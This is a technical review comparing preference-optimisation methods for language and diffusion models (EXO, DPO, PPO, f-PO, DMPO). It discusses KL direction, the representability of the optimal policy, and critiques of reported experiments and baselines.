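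The two groups also use "mode" differently. Ji and colleagues mean a region that $\pi^*$ favours, while Tajwar and colleagues mean whatever the current policy favours, good or bad. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the log probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell, so the freed probability went to responses outside the dataset. With the larger Mistral 7B and a dataset whose paired responses differed more, the chosen responses gained probability. EXO-pref does not prevent the fall seen with Pythia, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

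### Can a language model represent the optimal policy?

If the network can represent $\pi^*$, both losses have the same minimum, so Ji and colleagues need a reason to think it cannot. They point out that $\pi^*$ is an energy-based model, in which a score for the complete response determines its probability, whereas a language model is autoregressive and has to generate the response one token at a time.

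Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write out what this requires. Unrolled, their formula for the optimal next-token probability is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{sft}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations} \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

To pick the first word correctly, the policy must predict how well the SFT model's continuations would score on average, whereas the reward model only has to score a finished response.

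Ji and colleagues also rely on a theorem by Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), who used computational complexity to prove that autoregressive models cannot match every energy-based model, even in the strings they allow or the way they rank them. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish that $\pi^*$ is one of the models they cannot match for a given SFT policy and reward model, or how large the mismatch would be. Ji and colleagues do not measure the mismatch in their experiments.

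The argument also depends on the reward model capturing something the policy cannot, because otherwise the direction of the KL does not affect the final result. Shi and colleagues analyse a special case in which the reward model can express only the rewards that some policy implies through $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{sft}})$. They prove that RLHF and DPO then produce equally good policies, even if neither can match the true preferences. All the error enters at the reward-modelling stage, and the policy can represent the optimum for the learned reward exactly, so forward and reverse KL again share a minimum. It is plausible that a reward model captures more than the policy even when the two networks are the same size, since the reward model has the easier task, but this is an assumption about trained networks that needs measurement.

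### When DPO goes wrong

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They score each resulting policy on the alignment objective, using the true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π* | Both reach π* | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot represent π* | RLHF at least as good | Either may win |

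In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, RLHF beat an online version of DPO when the policy was weakened by freezing half of its layers. DPO did better when the reward model was weakened instead.

The lower-left cell is the closest to Ji and colleagues' argument. The policy with the lowest reverse KL is also the best available by this measure, so minimising forward KL, or any other criterion, can at best match it. The result therefore does not establish that DPO loses because of its KL direction. The upper-right cell shows a risk for EXO-rw, which also depends on a learned reward model and would inherit its errors.

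Shi and colleagues find a second advantage for RLHF that doesn't depend on capacity. If the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, a reward model can use this sparsity to learn from $n$ comparisons with error on the order of $k \log d / n$. In their construction, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, because the sum over continuations mixes the few relevant features with the rest of the SFT model's behaviour.

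Gopalan and colleagues give a sharper example of DPO failing. A policy chooses among three responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, where $\theta$ is its only parameter. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and training starts from $\theta = 0$. The second response is the best, so $\theta$ should fall. But if most of the data compares the first response with the third, DPO raises $\theta$, because only a positive $\theta$ makes the first response likelier than the third. The best response then loses probability and the expected reward drops below its starting value, even with unlimited, correctly generated labels.

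The KL direction cannot be the cause of DPO's failure here. Gopalan and colleagues assume a large $\beta$, which keeps $\pi^*$ close to the SFT policy, and the forward and reverse KL are equal to leading order for nearby distributions. Minimising either KL over full policies gives $\theta \approx -1/(2\beta)$, which is in the right direction. DPO also moves in the right direction, to about $-0.43/\beta$, if the dataset contains all three comparisons equally often. EXO-pref would fail on the lopsided data just as DPO does. With the recommended smoothing, it would move about three times as far as DPO in the wrong direction, because it exaggerates preferences on which annotators are split.

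Their remedy, AuxDPO, keeps DPO's likelihood and adds an adjustable correction to each response's implied reward. A penalty restricts the corrections to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro. AuxDPO scored 39.3%, DPO 27.1% and the starting model 25.4%. So at least some of DPO's trouble with limited policies can be fixed without reversing the KL.

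Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, attribute the problem to the SFT policy. Under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one equal the SFT policy's log odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. If the SFT policy makes the rejected response 150 times as likely as the chosen one, the reward gap is 0.2 and $\beta = 0.05$, then $\pi^*$ still makes the rejected response about 2.7 times as likely. Yang and colleagues prove that in such cases a policy can improve on the SFT policy, and so lower its DPO loss, while still favouring the rejected response.

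They conclude that DPO and RLHF therefore optimise different objectives, but that conclusion is too strong. DPO's derivation never requires $\pi^*$ to favour the chosen response, and with unlimited data and capacity $\pi^*$ still minimises the DPO loss. Their calculation does show that $\pi^*$ itself can order a pair wrongly. PPO and EXO have the same target $\pi^*$, so they have this problem too.

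### Does forward KL spread and reverse KL concentrate?

Ji and colleagues illustrate the third step with the textbook picture of a curve with one peak fitted to a target with two. Forward KL puts the peak in the valley between them. Something similar can happen with text. If the two good answers are "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy", and the model must choose each word independently, the best fit under forward KL gives every word a probability of one half. Half of the model's answers are then "Paris, Italy" or "Rome, France". The best fit under reverse KL produces only one of the two correct answers.

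A transformer would not make this mistake, because it conditions each word on the previous ones. The picture shows what forward KL does to a severely limited model. How far it applies to a large language model depends on the mismatch between that model and $\pi^*$, which has not been measured.

Tajwar and colleagues offer a different reason to expect concentration, which does not require a limited model at all. They consider a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, so that it can match any target $q$. One gradient step changes the log probability of response $i$, up to a shared constant, in proportion to

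$$q_i - p_i \;\;\text{(forward KL)}, \qquad p_i\left(\log \frac{q_i}{p_i} + D(p \,\|\, q)\right) \;\;\text{(reverse KL)},$$

where $p$ is the current policy. With three responses, for example, the pushes could be:

| Response | Current probability | Target | Forward-KL push | Reverse-KL push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

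Responses 1 and 2 are equally good. Forward KL gives a larger push to response 2, whose probability is further below its target, while reverse KL gives a larger push to response 1, which the policy already produces more often. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the direction of the KL could matter in practice even if the second step of Ji and colleagues' argument is wrong. However, this analysis covers only the exact divergences, not the versions that EXO and DPO estimate from a few samples.

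The most direct evidence from Ji and colleagues is a comparison of trained policies with $\pi^*$ on the sentiment task, in which GPT-2 Large continues a film review from the IMDb dataset and a classifier supplies the true reward. For the prompt "This Fox spectacle was a big hit when released in", they drew 256 continuations from the SFT policy and sorted them by their SFT probability. They then estimated how much the EXO policy, the DPO policy and $\pi^*$ each changed the probability of these continuations relative to the SFT policy. EXO closely matched $\pi^*$ on continuations that were likely under the SFT policy, while DPO gave too much weight to the long tail of unlikely ones. Ji and colleagues report the same pattern on ten more test prompts.

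This is what the theory predicts, but the test is weak. It covers about a dozen prompts from one task, and readers have to judge the fit by eye from smoothed curves. Both policies learned from preference pairs, while the theorems about KL direction concern $K \to \infty$ with a reward model. Both methods also used the same $\beta_\pi$, which does not regularise them equally. If DPO moved less far from the SFT policy, that alone could have left it with too much of the tail. A sample of 256 SFT continuations may also include few that resemble what the trained policies usually write. A better test would train EXO-rw and DPO-rw until they were equally far from the SFT policy, then estimate both divergences from $\pi^*$ using samples from each distribution.

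### Is concentration what users want?

Ji and colleagues favour concentration because they think a deployed model should produce responses that score well. Minimising the forward KL sacrifices some of that quality for diversity, which they consider rational only if the additional responses are also good. They add that minimising the reverse KL does not simply collapse the policy onto one response, since it also rewards the policy for keeping its entropy high.

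This concentration is reasonable for someone who asks a question and reads one answer. It is less suitable for someone who wants ten different story ideas, or for a developer who samples many attempts at a problem and keeps the best. Go and colleagues' reverse-KL policy, for example, had low diversity. Concentration also makes a bad reward model more harmful, because the policy may settle on responses that the reward model scores too highly. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate reward model is "more vital" for PPO and EXO for this reason.

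Tajwar and colleagues' experiments suggest when concentration helps. In one set of synthetic tasks, the reward depended only on response length. When the best length was already typical of the SFT policy, DPO did about as well as plain imitation of the chosen responses. When the best responses were much shorter than usual, DPO did far better than imitation and reached an average length of 1. PPO does minimise the reverse KL, but it averaged 20.5 with large variation, so the direction of the KL did not determine which method did better.

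Diversity also depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the SFT policy finds two valid answers equally likely, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, perhaps only through noise. At Ji and colleagues' recommended $\beta$ of 0.05, the odds under $\pi^*$ are then $e^{4} \approx 55$ to 1. A policy that matched $\pi^*$ perfectly would give the lower-scored answer less than 2% of the time, whether it was trained with the forward or the reverse KL. At $\beta = 1$ the odds would be only 1.2 to 1, so a developer who wants both answers would have to raise $\beta$.

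## Experiments comparing EXO with DPO and PPO

The theory does not establish whether EXO trains better models than DPO, so the evidence for EXO is mainly experimental. Ji and colleagues published the main experiments in 2024. They used language models of at most 6 billion parameters, and EXO beat both DPO and PPO on every task. Some of its leads over DPO are too large to be due to chance. But the settings favoured EXO, and later tests on somewhat larger models give it less support.

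### Film reviews with a known reward

In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Large continues film reviews and a classifier supplies the true reward, which is unknown when humans supply the preferences. At successive points in training, Ji and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 512 test prompts and measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the SFT policy. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives a curve called a frontier. A higher frontier means that a method gets more reward at the same KL divergence.

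The methods were trained either directly on pairs labelled by the classifier or with a reward model fitted to such pairs. EXO had the highest frontier in both settings, and it reached high rewards in fewer training steps than DPO or PPO.

With $K = 4$ responses per prompt, DPO-rw did better than ordinary DPO, but with $K = 8$ it got worse. EXO-rw's frontier began to converge as $K$ grew. Ji and colleagues attribute DPO-rw's decline to the forward KL, which its loss approximates more closely as $K$ increases.

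This is their best evidence that the direction of the KL matters, because EXO-rw and DPO-rw used the same coefficients and differ only in the order of the two distributions. However, one of those coefficients, $\beta_r = 0.1$, may suit DPO-rw badly, because it makes the target $p_r$ so lopsided. In the earlier example of four responses, with $\beta_\pi = 0.5$, the pushes on the log probabilities at the start of training are:

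| Reward | EXO-rw, β_r = 0.1 | DPO-rw, β_r = 0.1 | DPO-rw, β_r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.88 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| 1 | +0.63 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| 0 | −0.63 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| −1 | −1.88 | −0.13 | −0.11 |

At $\beta_r = 0.1$, DPO-rw pushes the second-best response down as hard as the worst one. With $K = 8$, it would push down seven of the eight responses, including some that may be nearly as good as the best. At $\beta_r = 1$, the value implicit in ordinary DPO, it would barely move the second-best response. A softer target might therefore have prevented the decline, but Ji and colleagues don't report trying one with DPO-rw.

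### Summaries and dialogue

In the experiments on human preferences, Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on two public datasets. In TL;DR the model summarises Reddit posts, and in Anthropic-HH it gives a helpful reply in a conversation. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the SFT policy and with the chosen responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won. Best-of-128 samples 128 responses from the SFT policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy further.

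| Method | Summaries: vs SFT | Summaries: vs chosen | Dialogue: vs SFT | Dialogue: vs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on preference pairs* | | | | |
| DPO-pref | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO-pref | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| *Using a reward model* | | | | |
| PPO | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
| DPO-rw | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO-rw | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| Best-of-128 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

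Each figure comes from 100 prompts, with GPT-4 judging every pair in both orders to offset its position bias. The standard error is therefore at most about 5 points for one win rate and about 7 for the difference between two. EXO-pref leads DPO-pref by about 25 points on summaries, far more than sampling noise would produce. Its lead on dialogue is 14 or 15 points, about two standard errors. EXO-rw leads PPO by 8 to 17 points and DPO-rw by 8 to 23. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance, although all of them favour EXO.

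These errors account only for the choice of prompts. Repeating the training with a different random seed can also change a model's win rate, but Ji and colleagues give only one score per method.

The difference between EXO-rw and best-of-128 is within the margin of error. This is a good result for EXO, which needs to generate only one response per prompt instead of 128.

### The instruction-following test

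The largest model was ChatGLM2-6B. For this model, Ji and colleagues collected 83,000 preference pairs from human annotators and used another 49,000 prompts to train the policy. The test instructions were split evenly among multilingual ability, creative writing, open-ended questions and role play. The researchers compared EXO-rw with DPO, PPO and the SFT policy, using both GPT-4 and people as judges.

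EXO led its closest competitor by 10 points when GPT-4 judged the answers and by 5 when people did. The human test used 100 instructions, and three people judged each of the 300 pairs of answers. Having three judges reduces the noise from individual taste but doesn't add instructions, so the 5-point lead may reflect a modest advantage for EXO but could easily be chance.

### Dividing β between the policy and the reward

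For a policy of unlimited capacity, only the product of $\beta_\pi$ and $\beta_r$ matters. To see whether the split matters in practice, Ji and colleagues trained EXO-rw on dialogue with four splits of $\beta = 0.05$ and had GPT-4 judge the results:

| β_π | β_r | vs SFT | vs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 57.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | **83.5** | **60.0** |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 76.5 | 52.0 |

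The first three rows differ by little more than the noise. The last row, the only one for which EXO's theorem concerns the standard alignment objective, has the worst scores. They are close to DPO-rw's 75.5 and 49.0 in the main comparison, and the score against the chosen responses only equals PPO's 52.0.

Most of EXO-rw's advantage on dialogue disappears at $\beta_\pi = 1$, the setting where its theoretical justification is strongest. The standard errors are too large to establish that this setting is worse, but they also make it hard to attribute the advantage to exact optimisation of the standard objective.

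In a separate sweep, Ji and colleagues held $\beta_r$ at 0.1 and varied $\beta_\pi$ from 0.1 to 1. Lowering $\beta_\pi$ kept raising the win rate according to the reward model, but below 0.5 the win rate according to GPT-4 began to fall, so they chose 0.5.

### How strong were the baselines?

Ji and colleagues used the same hyperparameters throughout for EXO and DPO, which they consider fair. But they justify their choice of $\beta_\pi$ and $\beta_r$ by tuning EXO-rw, and they report no such search for DPO. The best row of the table above is also EXO-rw's entry in the main comparison.

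The same $\beta_\pi$ also regularises DPO and EXO-pref by different amounts. Where 70% of annotators agree, DPO would need a $\beta_\pi$ of about 0.15 to match the regularisation of EXO-pref at 0.5. The sentiment test accounts for this by comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT policy, but the summary and dialogue tests don't. Part of EXO-pref's large lead in those two tests may therefore come from moving further from the SFT policy, which DPO could also have done with a lower $\beta_\pi$.

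DPO performed much better in the original DPO paper's TL;DR test, where it won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. Ji and colleagues report 30.5% for DPO-pref and 52% for PPO, but the tests differ a good deal. The DPO paper used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at a sampling temperature of 0 and compared its output with reference summaries. Ji's team used the smaller Pythia at a temperature of 0.8 and compared its output with the chosen summaries from the preference data.

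The dialogue tests in the two papers are more alike. Both first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses, and both had GPT-4 compare the final model's responses with the chosen ones. DPO won more than half of these comparisons in its original paper, and its advantage was fairly stable across sampling temperatures. In the EXO experiments it won 37%. The EXO test included longer conversations while the original covered only single-turn ones, which may explain some of the gap. An undertuned DPO baseline would also explain it.

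Ji and colleagues ran a separate hyperparameter search for PPO, with 15 trials on film reviews and 10 in total on the human-preference datasets. They tuned the learning rates, the batch size, the length of training and the number of initial steps with the policy frozen, but they do not list $\beta$. Their PPO code sets it to 0.1 by default, twice EXO-rw's overall value of 0.05. If they kept the default, PPO's optimal policy was closer to the SFT policy than EXO-rw's was, which may partly explain PPO's lower win rates. Ten trials is also few for an algorithm that they describe as sensitive to its settings.

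### Exploiting the reward model

Despite the KL penalty, Ji and colleagues found cases of reward over-optimisation, in which a policy earns a high score from the reward model without giving better responses. Comparing the two judges gives a rough idea of the problem. On dialogue, these are the win rates against the chosen responses:

| Method | Reward model | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
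| PPO | 74.0 | 52.0 | 22.0 |
| EXO-rw | 87.2 | 60.0 | 27.2 |
| DPO-rw | 81.3 | 49.0 | 32.3 |
| Best-of-128 | 98.2 | 63.0 | 35.2 |

If concentrating on the outputs that the reward model scores highest made a policy more vulnerable to the reward model's errors, the difference between its win rates under the reward model and under GPT-4 should be larger for EXO-rw and PPO than for DPO-rw. The difference is smaller for both on dialogue, but summaries show the expected pattern. There, EXO-rw falls from 76.4% under the reward model to 64.0% under GPT-4, while DPO-rw rises slightly, from 39.8% to 41.0%. GPT-4 is also biased, so these differences are at best a rough measure of over-optimisation.

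### f-PO: between EXO and DPO

Han and colleagues extended the comparison to losses between EXO-pref and DPO. Their method, f-PO, can use many divergences, but the most successful was a family with one adjustable parameter, $\alpha$. The loss approaches EXO-pref's as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and DPO's as it approaches 1. On Pythia-2.8B and the dialogue dataset, the win rate changed smoothly with $\alpha$ and was highest at 0.1, close to EXO-pref. This supports EXO's advantage over DPO in that setting, although they followed the EXO paper's hyperparameters, which may put DPO at a disadvantage.

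They then compared f-PO with EXO on both datasets, again with GPT-4 as judge. Each cell gives the win rate against the SFT policy, then against the chosen response:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| EXO-pref | 83.0 / 55.0 | 73.0 / 51.0 |
| f-PO on preference pairs | 84.0 / 61.5 | 80.5 / 56.0 |
| EXO-rw | 88.5 / 64.0 | 83.5 / 60.0 |
| f-PO with a reward model | 87.5 / 60.0 | 85.0 / 63.5 |

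Han and colleagues copied the EXO figures from the original paper but misprinted 88.5 as 84.5. With the correct number, f-PO with a reward model is behind EXO-rw on both summarisation measures. Their claim that f-PO beats EXO by a significant margin in both settings is therefore wrong for summarisation with a reward model. The pairwise version of f-PO is ahead of EXO-pref on all four measures, but by at most 7.5 points, and GPT-4 again judged only 100 prompts.

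They also trained base and instruction-tuned versions of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and again tuned $\alpha$. This time they chose values very close to DPO's end of the family, with 0.99 for three of the four versions and 0.925 for the other.

These runs also borrowed a change from SimPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the log ratio to the SFT policy with the average log probability per token and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Without the SFT policy, the loss can no longer strictly be interpreted as a distance from $\pi^*$, so the result doesn't refute the theory behind EXO. It does suggest that the best loss depends on the rest of the training recipe.

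On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, f-PO's length-controlled win rates were 5.0 to 8.6 points above DPO's but only 0.6 to 2.2 points above SimPO's. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore seems to come from SimPO's changes rather than the choice of divergence. Han and colleagues did not include EXO in this comparison, so it does not directly measure EXO's performance on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

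### A rerun by another group

Chen, Liu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) ran EXO as one of the baselines for MC-PO, a method that picks rejected responses the current policy still rates highly. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, they report that MC-PO outperforms existing methods on popular alignment benchmarks.

However, their setup doesn't show EXO at its best. They used TRL's pairwise loss and set $\beta$ to 0.01, a fiftieth of the recommended $\beta_\pi$. At the recommended settings, the policy reaches EXO-pref's stopping margin of 6.91 after shifting the pair's log odds by about 14. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it would have to shift them by 691, so the stopping point would have no effect in practice. A fair test on current models would tune $\beta_\pi$ separately for each method and include EXO-rw.

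### Image generation

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the reverse-KL loss to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Its method, DMPO, applies EXO-pref's loss to individual denoising steps. The margin measures how much more the model's noise prediction has improved on the preferred image than on the rejected one. Several of the f-PO researchers also worked on DMPO.

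In a toy test with two clusters of preferred points in a 6 to 4 ratio, DMPO's samples gathered in the larger cluster, while samples from Diffusion-DPO, the DPO equivalent for images, spread out. The argument about KL direction predicts this behaviour for small models.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned three versions of Stable Diffusion on Pick-a-Pic V2, a dataset with about 851,000 usable preference pairs. Five automatic scoring models compared the images with those from Diffusion-DPO. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, DMPO won the following percentages:

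| Base model | PickScore | HPS | CLIP | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 73.4 | 77.2 | 56.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 51.5 | 67.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 61.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 54.5 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 53.4 | 57.2 |

DMPO had a clear lead on the oldest model and a smaller lead on the two newer ones. On Stable Diffusion XL, it was about even on two measures and scored lower on aesthetics. People also preferred DMPO to every baseline in a study with 100 prompts and 1,500 judgments, but the study covered only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

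Diffusion-DPO was a weak baseline on that model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning had higher average scores than Diffusion-DPO on all five measures for the Pick-a-Pic prompts. DMPO won 67.2% of comparisons with supervised fine-tuning by PickScore, but only 50.2% to 53.2% by the other four measures. DMPO's win over Diffusion-DPO on that model is therefore only modest evidence for the reverse KL, since supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected images, did nearly as well on most measures.
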